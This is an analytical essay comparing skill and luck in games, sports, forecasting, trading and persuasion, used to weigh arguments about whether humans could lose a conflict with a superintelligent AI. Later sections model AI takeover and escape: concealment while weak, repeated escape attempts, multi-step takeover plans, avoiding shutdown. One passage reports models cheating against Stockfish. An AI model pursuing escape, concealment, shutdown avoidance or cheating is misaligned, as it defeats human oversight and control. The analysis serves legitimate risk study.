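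Another way to compare games is to rate the players with an Elo system and see how widely the ratings spread, as Peter Duersch, Marco Lambrecht and Jörg Oechssler did for several games. *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (Edelkamp, 2021) reports their finding that poker has about as much skill as chess would if a coin toss decided 75% of games. Someone who always won at ordinary chess would win 62.5% of such games.

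### The World Series of Poker

The economists Steven Levitt and Thomas Miles studied the 2010 World Series of Poker, an annual set of tournaments in Las Vegas. They had complete rankings, so they could count the losers as well as the famous winners. Before looking at the results, they identified a group of highly skilled players. These players earned an average return of more than 30% on their entry fees, while everyone else lost about 15% on average.

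Levitt and Miles chose the skilled group in advance, which avoided labelling players skilled just because they had recently won. But an average return is a poor guide to a single tournament, where a few large prizes make up much of the winnings. A skilled player can easily lose the entry fee in most tournaments and still make a profit over the year.

Rachel Croson, Peter Fishman and Devin Pope studied players who reached the last 18 of a major poker tournament. Those who had finished higher in earlier tournaments tended to finish higher again. According to Potter van Loon and colleagues, the differences in skill were similar to those in a matching sample of professional golfers. The comparison covers only people who had already done very well, so it leaves out the much wider gap between professionals and beginners.

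### The better team in four sports leagues

Sports teams play too few games for their win–loss records to measure their strength precisely. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How Often Does the Best Team Win?*, used bookmakers' odds instead. They collected the odds for about 55,000 games between 2006 and 2016 in the top North American leagues for basketball (NBA), American football (NFL), ice hockey (NHL) and baseball (MLB). After removing the bookmakers' margin, they checked the odds against the results and found no sign of bias.

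They then estimated each team's strength week by week, allowing for home advantage. To compare the leagues, they drew 1,000 random pairs of teams from each and calculated the better team's chance of winning at a neutral venue. The table gives the median chance and what it would mean for a best-of-seven series.

| League | Better team wins one game | Better team wins best of seven | Best team has the best season record |
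|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 67% | 83% | 45% |
| NFL | 64% | 78% | 30% |
| NHL | 57% | 65% | 32% |
| MLB | 56% | 63% | 31% |

The better team had more than a 75% chance of winning in 27% of basketball pairings, but almost never in baseball or hockey. At their peak in 2007, the New England Patriots, the strongest team in the data, had an 87% chance of beating an average NFL team. They won all 16 regular-season games and then lost the Super Bowl, the championship final.

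The last column comes from a simpler model in *Randomness in Competitions* (2012), by the physicist Eli Ben-Naim and colleagues. They assumed that the weaker team has the same chance of an upset in every game, and estimated that chance at 44% in MLB, 41% in the NHL and 37% in the other two leagues. Single games are least predictable in baseball, but because its season is long, its best team finishes first about as often as the NFL's best team does.

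Ben-Naim and Hengartner found in *How to Choose a Champion* that the number of games a league needs to identify its best team reliably grows with the cube of the number of teams. In a league of *N* teams, the best and second-best have nearly the same record against everyone else, and the gap between their average results shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. The effect of luck on a team's average result shrinks only with the square root of the number of games it plays, so each team must play about *N*² games, which makes about *N*³ for the whole league.

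With 30 teams and an upset rate of 44%, the best team's average share of wins is 0.12/29, or 0.4 percentage points, above the second-best team's. By the same bell-curve calculation as for chess and poker, the best team would need about 79,000 games, or nearly 490 baseball seasons, to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead of the second-best. This estimate is somewhat too high because the model assumes that the best team beats the worst no more often than it beats the second-best.

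Ben-Naim and Hengartner found that eliminating the weakest teams after a short preliminary round reduces the number of games needed. With one such round, the total number of games grows as *N* to the power 1.8 instead of 3, where *N* is the number of teams.

### The paradox of skill

Luck decides many games in a professional league even though all the teams are extremely good. The investment writer Michael Mauboussin calls this the paradox of skill. When all competitors improve and the gaps in skill between them shrink, luck stays the same and so accounts for more of the differences in results. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould had used similar reasoning to explain why batting averages above .400 disappeared from major-league baseball even though the players had improved.

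The estimates of Lopez and colleagues can be used to work out the size of the effect in baseball. Over 162 games, luck alone gives a team's winning percentage a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. The differences in strength between teams add a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Variances add, so luck's share of the variation in season records is

3.9² / (3.9² + 4.5²) = 43%

Luck's share would rise to about 75% if the spread in strength fell by half, even if every team played better than before. In the NBA, where teams differ much more in strength, the same calculation puts luck's share at only about 10%.

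Evidence of the paradox in records of play is mixed. Potter van Loon and colleagues cite a study by Kyle Siler, who found that online poker players differ less in style and performance at higher stakes, where the players are presumably better. But in their own data, past results predicted later ones best at medium stakes, and slightly better at high stakes than at low stakes. In hockey, the top teams became less dominant after 2009, but Lopez and colleagues note that this may be because a change to the points system encouraged more overtime games.

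The paradox depends on the whole field improving together. A baseball team that improved while its rivals stayed the same would win more of its games, and a major-league team playing amateurs would win nearly all of them. The paradox also differs from what happens between chess engines, which can draw often even when one is clearly stronger, because the weaker one seldom makes a losing mistake.

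## Arguments about how far real-world contests resemble chess

Chess, poker and league sports all have fixed rules, known sides and an agreed end, but a conflict between people and a more capable AI might have none of these. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, ask whether people, who increasingly lose games to the best AI systems, would also lose out if AI became as skilled at acting in the real world. Writers who disagree about the answer mostly agree about the games but differ over which of their features carry over to real-world conflicts.

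### Rich domains

Arbital's contributors think a cleverer side has more ways to win in the real world than on a board, because the real world is a "rich" domain. The entry *Rich domain* sets two conditions, both relative to the intelligence of whoever is trying to understand the domain. First, the possible strategies must be too many and too irregular for them to find all the best ones. Second, what is known about how the domain works must make it hard to prove that some event cannot happen or that some goal cannot be reached.

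The entry treats richness as a matter of degree. It ranks logical tic-tac-toe, logical chess and logical Go as the narrowest examples, followed by real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole. Yudkowsky's *Logical game* defines a logical game as an imaginary one in which the universe contains only the board and two players, and the rules are the laws of physics. Logical chess is far too large to search, but it fails the second condition because an observer can still prove that a lone king will never give checkmate. In real-world chess, a player can bribe, drug or shoot the opponent, or move the pieces while nobody is looking.

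Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* adds subtler methods, such as choosing a move that is especially likely to fool this opponent, or tampering with the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. A player might also bypass the game and get what winning was supposed to bring in some other way. To make "almost all" precise, the entry proposes that a superintelligence has at least a one-in-three chance of being "cognitively uncontainable", meaning that people cannot foresee all the strategies open to it. It excepts only systems whose options are as limited as those of a program that just reports whether mathematical statements are provable. The entry gives no data for the figure.

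Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a stronger form, in which people would not recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the 11th century could understand cooling a house by running river water over a surface, but could make no sense of a sketch of an air conditioner, because they would not know the facts that make it work.

According to the same entry, an AI can also be unpredictable while being less competent than a person overall, if it searches among strategies that people handle badly. Richness therefore explains why a winner's methods might surprise the loser, but not who wins. The weaker side has more options too. For example, a losing chess player in the real world could bribe the referee. The argument therefore depends on the further claim that the cleverer side will find and carry out more of these options.

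*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses chess for more than one purpose. The book offers Stockfish as an example of a machine that in some sense "wants" to win, as Kraus (2025) notes in a review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The online supplement claims that an observer can predict the winner but not the moves. The chapter "We'd Lose" argues that humanity would lose a fight with a superintelligence. The book's *Resources for Chapter 6* lists questions the chapter answers, including how an AI could threaten people from inside a computer and whether decisive technology would take a long time to develop. The chess examples do not settle either question, so the case for humanity's defeat needs other support.

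*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI* uses AlphaZero's chess to argue by analogy that a superintelligence's inventions might look familiar, since it would need energy and obey known physics. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for hundreds of years and found no secret shortcut to winning. It did the familiar things more consistently, and it still lost 24 of 1,200 games to Stockfish. A commenter replied that Go looks different, and that extrapolating from tic-tac-toe through chess to Go, in order of richness, leads to a different conclusion.

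Three board games provide little basis for extrapolation. But the argument from AlphaZero also has a gap, because an opponent who recognises every move can still lose. If a superintelligence used familiar methods, it would be easier to understand but not necessarily easier to beat.

### Whether people are already near the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to have large but gradual effects, like those of electricity. They accept that machines dramatically outperform people at chess, and attribute this to human limitations such as speed. But they think that in many other areas events are partly random, which imposes an "irreducible error", and that people already perform close to the limit this sets. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, quotes their passage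 on chess.

Suppose the best possible forecaster would get 72% of a certain kind of question right, and good human forecasters get 70%. Then no machine, however intelligent, could beat those humans by more than two percentage points. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan argues that most tasks are not like chess. He distinguishes the computational limits that hold people back in chess from intrinsic limits, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. For example, thinking faster does not reveal what a new drug does to patients.

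*AI is Not Normal Technology* answers with two counterexamples. People's accuracy at predicting protein structures had levelled off at about 40%, and the program AlphaFold reached about 90%. AI systems have also proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for years. People were not near an irreducible limit in either case, and speed alone does not explain the gap between people and AI. The essay adds that people, with their present level of understanding, may be unable to tell how random the world is.

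Both counterexamples show that people can mistake their own limit for a natural one, but they are weak evidence about elections or wars because they have definite answers, no opponent and little role for chance. Sotala gives a more general reply in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence*. He accepts that noise accumulates, so that looking further ahead can require exponentially more measurements, as in weather forecasting, but argues that the existence of a limit does not show that people are close to it. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* suggests testing this by seeing whether AI levels off at or slightly above the best human forecasters, as it should if people are near the limit in forecasting.

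Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that chess players once believed the same thing. Kasparov argued from 1998 until at least 2017 that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone, but the human partner had stopped adding anything by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor know this history and treat chess as a special case. Whether human partners stop being useful in other fields depends on whether they have something the machine lacks, such as private information or legal authority.

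### Intelligence against other advantages

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that a gap in intelligence produces a matching gap in power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes from knowledge that other people accumulated and from institutions that let him trade with them. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

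Grace finds only modest rewards for intelligence among people living today. People with an IQ of 130 have incomes roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year higher than people with an average IQ. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI might have little of any of them. Grace responds to the objection that people are too alike for such comparisons to reveal much by arguing that human ability varies widely in some fields, including chess, where she puts the best and worst players about 2,000 Elo points apart.

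Grace's argument applies best to a system somewhat cleverer than any one person. If developers keep building more capable systems and running more copies, the comparison shifts from a lone genius to a society of geniuses. Grace herself thinks that AI systems as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could take over the world, and that AI may well surpass people at absorbing information and coordinating. She concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern but sees no way to show that disaster is overwhelmingly likely. The threshold for a takeover would rise over time, because people would have better tools and might have other AI systems on their side.

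titotal makes a related argument about resources, in reply to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. titotal, who beat Stockfish when it started without a queen, argues that some imbalance of resources will always defeat any level of intelligence. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might still depend on them for electricity and computers while the world's armies combined against it. People might also win with the help of a less intelligent AI that they could control.

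One commenter on titotal's experiment blamed the result on Stockfish, which chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, and pointed to the success of the Leela odds programs, which take human mistakes into account. Their success suggests that people need a larger handicap to win reliably, but it doesn't refute titotal, since strong players still beat Leela when the handicap is large enough. titotal says the experiment is very little help in working out what advantage in a real conflict would be equivalent to an extra queen.

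A reader of titotal's essay made the more damaging objection that a clever AI would not reveal itself while it was weak. People cannot use their larger resources in a conflict they do not know has begun. This objection is about information, because it depends on the AI being able to hide.

### Nine features and the favourite's chance

The disagreements are easier to compare one feature of a contest at a time. In the table, the favourite is the more skilled side, and each game isolates one feature as far as possible.

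| Feature | Usual effect on the favourite's chance | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Lowers it | Backgammon |
| Many trials instead of one | Raises it | A long poker match compared with one session |
| Hidden information | Lowers it | Stratego |
| Room above human skill | Raises it | Go compared with tic-tac-toe |
| A stalemate is enough for the weaker side | Lowers it | Chess between top programs |
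| The weaker side starts with more resources | Lowers it | Chess at odds |
| More than two parties | Lowers it | Diplomacy |
| Slow feedback | Lowers it if the favourite still has to learn | A first game against Leela at odds |
| Breakable rules | Either | Real-world chess |

In backgammon both players see the whole board, and only the dice are random. If luck alone settles a share *c* of contests and the better side wins all the others, the better side wins 1 − *c*/2 of all contests, so to win 95% of the time it can leave no more than one in ten to luck. A skilled side can sometimes improve its chances by avoiding gambles, while a weaker side may do better by taking them.

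Repeating a contest helps the favourite when the side with more wins comes out ahead, but it can help the weaker side under other rules, such as when that side needs only one win. A burglar with a 5% chance of getting past a guard each night has a 92% chance of getting in at least once over fifty nights. An AI that could keep trying to escape human control would be in the burglar's position, however skilled its guards were. If people would shut it down after one failed attempt, it would have only one chance.

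Hidden information forces good Stratego players to act partly at random, which protects the weaker side. Outside games, secrecy can protect either side. titotal concedes that secret information, a wider choice of strategies, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent party. But developers can hide tests from an AI and run copies of it as often as they like, much as researchers studied KataGo before beating it. Secrecy helps the AI more if it can conceal its plans than if people can examine it this closely.

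Grace lists tasks that leave little room to improve on human skill. People already solve Rubik's cubes reliably, forks already provide most of the value that a fork can, and chaos limits weather forecasts however clever the forecaster. She expects more room in tasks limited by thinking speed, and in tasks where people use clumsy methods, as they did in arithmetic before calculators. She also expects room in competitive tasks, because it stays useful to be better than an opponent who keeps improving. Chess between top programs is an exception, since a program that defends almost perfectly draws even against a better one.

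It can be hard for players to judge how much room for skill there is above their own level. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Mr. Humman believes that he occupies the top tier of chess skill. The favourite also doesn't need to be better at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a drawn position that Stockfish evaluated as a win because it had extra material. It scored the position as a draw only after going through the moves one by one. Stockfish still beats any human over a whole game, because such positions seldom decide one.

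A stalemate protects the weaker side only if it lasts. A drawn chess game is over, and each player gets half a point. But if people prevent an AI from taking control this year, and it keeps running and improving, they may face the same contest next year from a worse position. In some conflicts the AI might be the side that needs only a stalemate, for example if its aim was to avoid being switched off.

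Extra resources help only a side that knows how to use them. As a child, titotal often lost to a much stronger father who played without his queen, because titotal kept giving pieces away. A business or an army can use one advantage to gain others, whereas a chess player can't buy another queen. Grace separates the assumption that whoever has more control now will tend to gain a larger share later from the assumption that greater intelligence will eventually outweigh a smaller starting share. People often combine the two, but only the second favours a clever newcomer with few resources.

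Like chess, the board game Diplomacy has no dice, but its seven players negotiate alliances. In a simple extension of the Bradley–Terry model to more than two parties, each party's chance of winning is its strength divided by the total strength of all parties. A favourite of strength 3 wins 75% of the time against one rival of strength 1, 60% against two such rivals and 25% against nine, though it is still the likeliest single winner in each case. If its rivals are too suspicious of one another to cooperate, the favourite can deal with them one at a time. However, Grace thinks people would have good reason to distrust AI systems whose values they could not check, which would make allies harder for an AI to find.

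Board games give quick feedback, since a player can finish one game and start another. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, contrast AlphaZero, which learned chess in a few hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand each round of testing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect economic policy and drug testing to be slow for similar reasons. The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress, replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. On this view, the delay comes from how much data current AI needs, and future AI might need less.

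The comparison with teenagers is not quite fair, because teenagers have had years of practice at seeing and moving before their first lesson. Researchers running a drug trial also have to wait for patients' bodies to respond, however little data they need. Sotala cites a survey of professions that found experts perform well in fields with good feedback, such as chess and weather forecasting, and poorly in others, such as stockbroking and judging parole cases. An AI may have plenty of room to improve on people in the second group, but it may also have little feedback to learn from.

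Slow feedback can also hurt the defenders. Leela's human opponents improved with practice, but people might have to respond to a new kind of attack without having practised. Slow feedback therefore favours whichever side can already do what the contest requires.

If players can break the rules, a game no longer has a skill ceiling, even one as simple as tic-tac-toe. A hypothetical example on Arbital is a tic-tac-toe program that gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its human opponent in the face. The weaker side can break the rules too. A human who is losing to Stockfish can unplug the computer, and Morris (2025) reports in *Sore loser* that some AI models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, cheated when they played against Stockfish.

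In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Laws, budgets and access controls are examples. These limits may still fail if an AI can persuade or deceive the people who enforce them. How persuasive AI can become is partly an empirical question.

### A plan with ten necessary steps

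Takeover plans usually require several things to go right. Suppose a plan has ten steps, all of them necessary, and each is 95% likely to succeed if the earlier ones have. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

A side that is very reliable at every step would still fail to complete the plan two times in five. Raising the chance of success at each step to 99% would raise the plan's chance of success to 90%, so a modest gain in skill at each step can matter a great deal over a long plan.

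The calculation works only if each step has a 95% chance of succeeding once the earlier steps have succeeded. If 95% is instead each step's overall chance, the plan's chance of success could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It would be 95% if a single cause, such as a mistaken belief about the opponent, ruined either every step or none. It would be 50% if no two steps ever failed together, because the ten 5% risks would then add up.

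Now suppose the planner can try each step again after a failure, with the same chance of success. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05², or 0.0025. The plan's chance becomes

(1 − 0.0025)¹⁰ = 0.975

Adding a second route to the same goal at each step has the same effect if the two routes fail independently. The table compares other possibilities.

| Plan | Chance of success |
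|---|---|
| Ten steps at 95%, one attempt each | 60% |
| Ten steps at 99%, one attempt each | 90% |
| Ten steps at 95%, with a second attempt at each | 97.5% |
| The same, but a failure alerts an opponent and the second attempt works half the time | 78% |
| A second attempt at seven of the steps only | 84% |
| Two independent ten-step plans at 95%, one attempt per step | 84% |

If the real world offers many routes to a goal, a clever planner may find several of them, and a list of ten "necessary" steps may include some that are not necessary. The number of routes alone does not determine the result, because an opponent who notices the first failure can close several at once.

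Defenders can also add steps. Ten more steps, each with a 95% chance of success, would cut the plan's overall chance from 60% to 36% if any failure ended the plan. If the planner could try each step twice without anyone reacting, the longer plan would still have a 95% chance of success. Extra barriers therefore protect people far better when someone notices the first failed attempt and prevents a second.

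## Results from forecasting, markets, persuasion and war

Based on their view of human limits, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers have since measured how well AI does at both.

### Forecasting tournaments

ForecastBench, a Forecasting Research Institute project, has AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events. Half the 500 questions in each round concern published data, such as share prices. The other half come from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their probability.

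A forecast's Brier score is the square of the gap between the probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, explain how ForecastBench turns the average into an index:

index = (1 − √average Brier score) × 100

The table shows the scores that Harford (2026) reported in October in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Someone who gives 70% to every event that happens and 30% to every event that doesn't scores 70. Superforecasters are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

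| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 100 |
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI system | 68.8 |
| Ordinary person | 62.8 |
| Language model with no special tuning | just over 61 |
| Answering 50% every time | 50 |

The best scores are much closer to guessing than to perfect foresight, but a better forecaster might not be able to gain the remaining 31 points. Suppose every event in the questions had a true chance of 89%. A forecaster who knew this would always answer 89%, and nobody could do better without learning more about the particular events. The average Brier score would be 0.89 × 0.11, or about 0.098, and the index would be about 69. We therefore can't tell from the index alone whether the superforecasters judged uncertain events perfectly or predictable ones imperfectly.

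AI systems caught up with superforecasters sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute had projected. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, the best of them from Cassi AI. Earlier that year, Kučinskas and colleagues had extended the trend and expected the best language models to draw level around May 2027, with a range from April 2026 to May 2028.

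The comparison is indirect, because the superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024 and the AI systems have since answered different ones. ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty, but the institute concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raises two more objections in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). The superforecasters had to answer many questions in a short time, and AI developers now know what kinds of data questions to expect and can prepare for them. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but both objections identify real differences between the two tests.

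### Beating the price

On the questions taken from prediction platforms, forecasters could see a recent market price, which acts as a joint forecast by everyone who had traded. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that submitting this price would score 70.9. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, since a few of the 527 sets would look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so, scoring 5.7 and 4.7 points above the price.

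ForecastBench also runs its own basic models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. According to Dominus, they typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. Copying the price would have scored higher than either. These models lack the search tools that specialised systems use, so their main obstacle was missing information.

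The *Financial Times* compared AI with superforecasters and the market on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Harford says the AI performed as well as the market, but no better. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment argues that an AI that relies on market prices will shift its forecast whenever the market overreacts to news, whereas Good Judgment's superforecasters kept theirs steady and were right.

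People can sometimes beat a market price too. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average Brier score of 0.086 for the superforecasters on 16 US Senate races, against 0.101 for prices on the prediction market Polymarket. Both scores assume that the Democrat won in Alaska, where counting had not finished, but the superforecasters scored better whoever won there. They had been more confident than the market that Democrats would win in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and all four did. If one national swing helped all four, these wins are closer to one correct forecast than to four independent ones.

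### Professionals against bots at Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus gives people and AI systems the same questions at nearly the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, and a team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus chose the ten best bots for a team by their results on the other 198 questions, so a bot could not get onto the team by being lucky on the questions the professionals answered. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

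For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score was 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the true answer. The next table combines results from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given the true answer if the professionals had given it 70%.

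| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The professionals won three of the first four tournaments by a statistically significant margin. They were also ahead in both 2026 tournaments, but by too little to rule out luck. The published interval for the spring result implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. If the professionals' true edge was 1.25 points, they would finish ahead in about three tournaments out of four, and would need about 570 shared questions for a 95% chance of finishing ahead. Luck matters even when the gap is wider. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*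 (2025) cites a calculation in which a forecaster with a good deal of random error added to its predictions beats a perfect forecaster in 24% of 50-question contests.

Individual professionals still did better than individual bots in the summer. They took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a separate and more open competition. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported in August that AI systems held five of the Cup's top ten places, including first. De Neufville, who works with one of the competing companies, had written a year earlier that language models could not match the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close and compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

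The results so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, because no AI has clearly beaten a team of trained people. But they also fit steady progress that happened to reach the human level in 2026. Whether AI scores now level off should help show which explanation is right. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, already judges that AI equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. He lists harder kinds of questions that are still untested, such as how one event would change the chance of another.

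### Hurricanes and the two-week limit

Tiny errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow until they spoil a weather forecast, even though forecasters face no opponent. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (August 2026) presents results for an AI model trained on global weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. It reports that the model's three-day hurricane forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones, and that a gain of this size had previously taken about a decade. The test covered forecasts of the path, strength and size of storms from recent seasons.

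The model's three-day forecasts of a storm's position are still off by about 100 kilometres on average. Storm strength has been harder for AI models in general to predict. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that these models persistently underestimate it.

*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October 2026 conventional models first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly forecast that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle. One storm is weak evidence of a model's skill, and the US National Hurricane Center does not rely on any single model. Its operations chief, Dan Brown, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" from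 one run to the next. The centre's specialists use live data from aircraft and satellites to decide which models to trust.

How far ahead such forecasts can eventually reach depends on how errors grow. If errors double every five days, whatever their size, each halving of the error in today's measurements adds five days of useful forecast. There would be no final limit, though each halving would cost more. But Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who gave the "butterfly effect" its name, argued that the smallest errors grow fastest. Suppose the first halving adds four days, the next adds two, the next adds one, and so on. Better measurements would always help, but they could never add more than eight days in total.

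Meteorologists have long put that limit at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged it with GraphCast, an earlier AI model. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the initial weather conditions given to GraphCast until its forecast matched what happened next. The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error after ten days. In a smaller set of cases with longer adjustment, the forecasts remained better than chance for 33 days.

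Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments used later weather. Matching past weather is also easier than predicting future weather. But in the main experiment, Vonich and Hakim fitted only the first 14 days, and the forecasts stayed better than the originals until nearly day 30. This suggests that missing information about the present causes much of the error at two weeks. Some of the adjustments must have compensated for GraphCast's own faults, though, because they reduced a second AI model's error by at most 21%.

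A second group doubts that AI models represent the limit correctly. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that very small errors grow much more slowly in AI weather models than in models based on physics. They trace this to training data that leaves out small, fast processes. The AI learns how those processes usually affect the large-scale weather, but not how quickly they magnify errors. In versions of one model with shorter time steps, errors grew more realistically, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. Ignoring detail can therefore improve a forecast, which makes it hard to infer the atmosphere's true limit from an AI's success.

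### Investors and trading contests

In a financial market, other traders work to remove the mistakes that a skilled trader profits from. A trader gains nothing from knowing something the price already reflects. Skill can therefore be high and rising while few people beat the market, as in the paradox of skill.

The best evidence that some traders are skilled comes from Taiwan, where researchers obtained complete trading records. In *The cross-section of speculator skill*, Barber, Lee and colleagues (2014) ranked people who bought and sold shares within a day by their results in one year. The next year, the top 500 earned an average of 0.38% a day after fees, while the lowest-ranked traders lost 0.29%. But fewer than 1% of day traders could reliably profit after fees.

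Mutual funds, which invest on behalf of the public, show much less persistence. Carhart's *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (1997) found that the top tenth of US share funds in one year beat the bottom tenth by about eight percentage points the next. Most of the gap came from the kinds of shares the funds happened to hold and from their costs. The rest was mainly the continued poor performance of the worst funds, so bad management was easier to predict than good management.

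Skill also takes a long time to show in investment returns. Suppose a manager beats the market by an average of two percentage points a year, and luck shifts the result by about eight points in a typical year. By the same arithmetic as for poker, the manager needs (1.645 × 8/2)², or about 43 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead of the market.

Live contests between AI models have been far shorter. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts in Alpha Arena, a contest that lasted about 17 days. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with a gain of about 22%, and DeepSeek's model gained about 5%. The other four lost money, with GPT-5 down by more than 60%.

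The winner could easily have won by luck. If each account's value typically moved by 5% a day, its return over 17 days would have a standard deviation of about 21%, and the best of six traders with no skill would gain about 26% on average. The contest was therefore too short to show that the winner traded well. The heavy losses are harder to blame on luck and may reflect reckless trading, although the models traded the same few currencies with borrowed money and so shared many of the same risks.

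*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) relays more impressive accounts from the founders of AI forecasting companies. One said that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If every price on Kalshi were fair, any betting plan that starts with $35 would end with $35 on average, so its chance of reaching $2 million would be at most 35 in 2 million, or about 1 in 57,000. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for one trader picked in advance. But if a million people tried this, as many as 17 could succeed by luck, and they would be the ones reporting their results. A second founder reported beating the stock market by 25%, which needs far less luck.

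These accounts do not necessarily conflict with Dominus's finding that no system demonstrably beat the prices on ForecastBench. A system in the benchmark has to answer every question, but a trader can choose the few markets where the price looks most wrong, and that choice can matter as much as forecasting well.

### Persuasion

Several experiments in 2025 compared AI with people who had an incentive to persuade. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran an online quiz with 1,242 participants for *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. Quiz takers could earn money for correct answers, and they chatted with a persuader who argued for either the right answer or a wrong one. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding.

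Quiz takers chose Claude's suggested answer 67.5% of the time and a human persuader's 59.9% of the time. When arguing for wrong answers, Claude lowered quiz takers' accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the humans lowered it by about 8. Because wrong answers cost the quiz takers money, this is a mild case of the kind of persuasion Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. But the stakes were small, the human persuaders were untrained, and Claude's advantage shrank as the quiz went on.

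*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated social and political questions with either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political leaning, it was the more persuasive side in 64% of the debates where one side did better. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. Human debaters did not benefit significantly from having the same facts.

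In a harder test, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with trained persuaders. They found its written arguments about as persuasive as those of the human experts (*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts on polarized U.S. political issues*). Both may have reached a limit, or this model may only have happened to match this group of experts.

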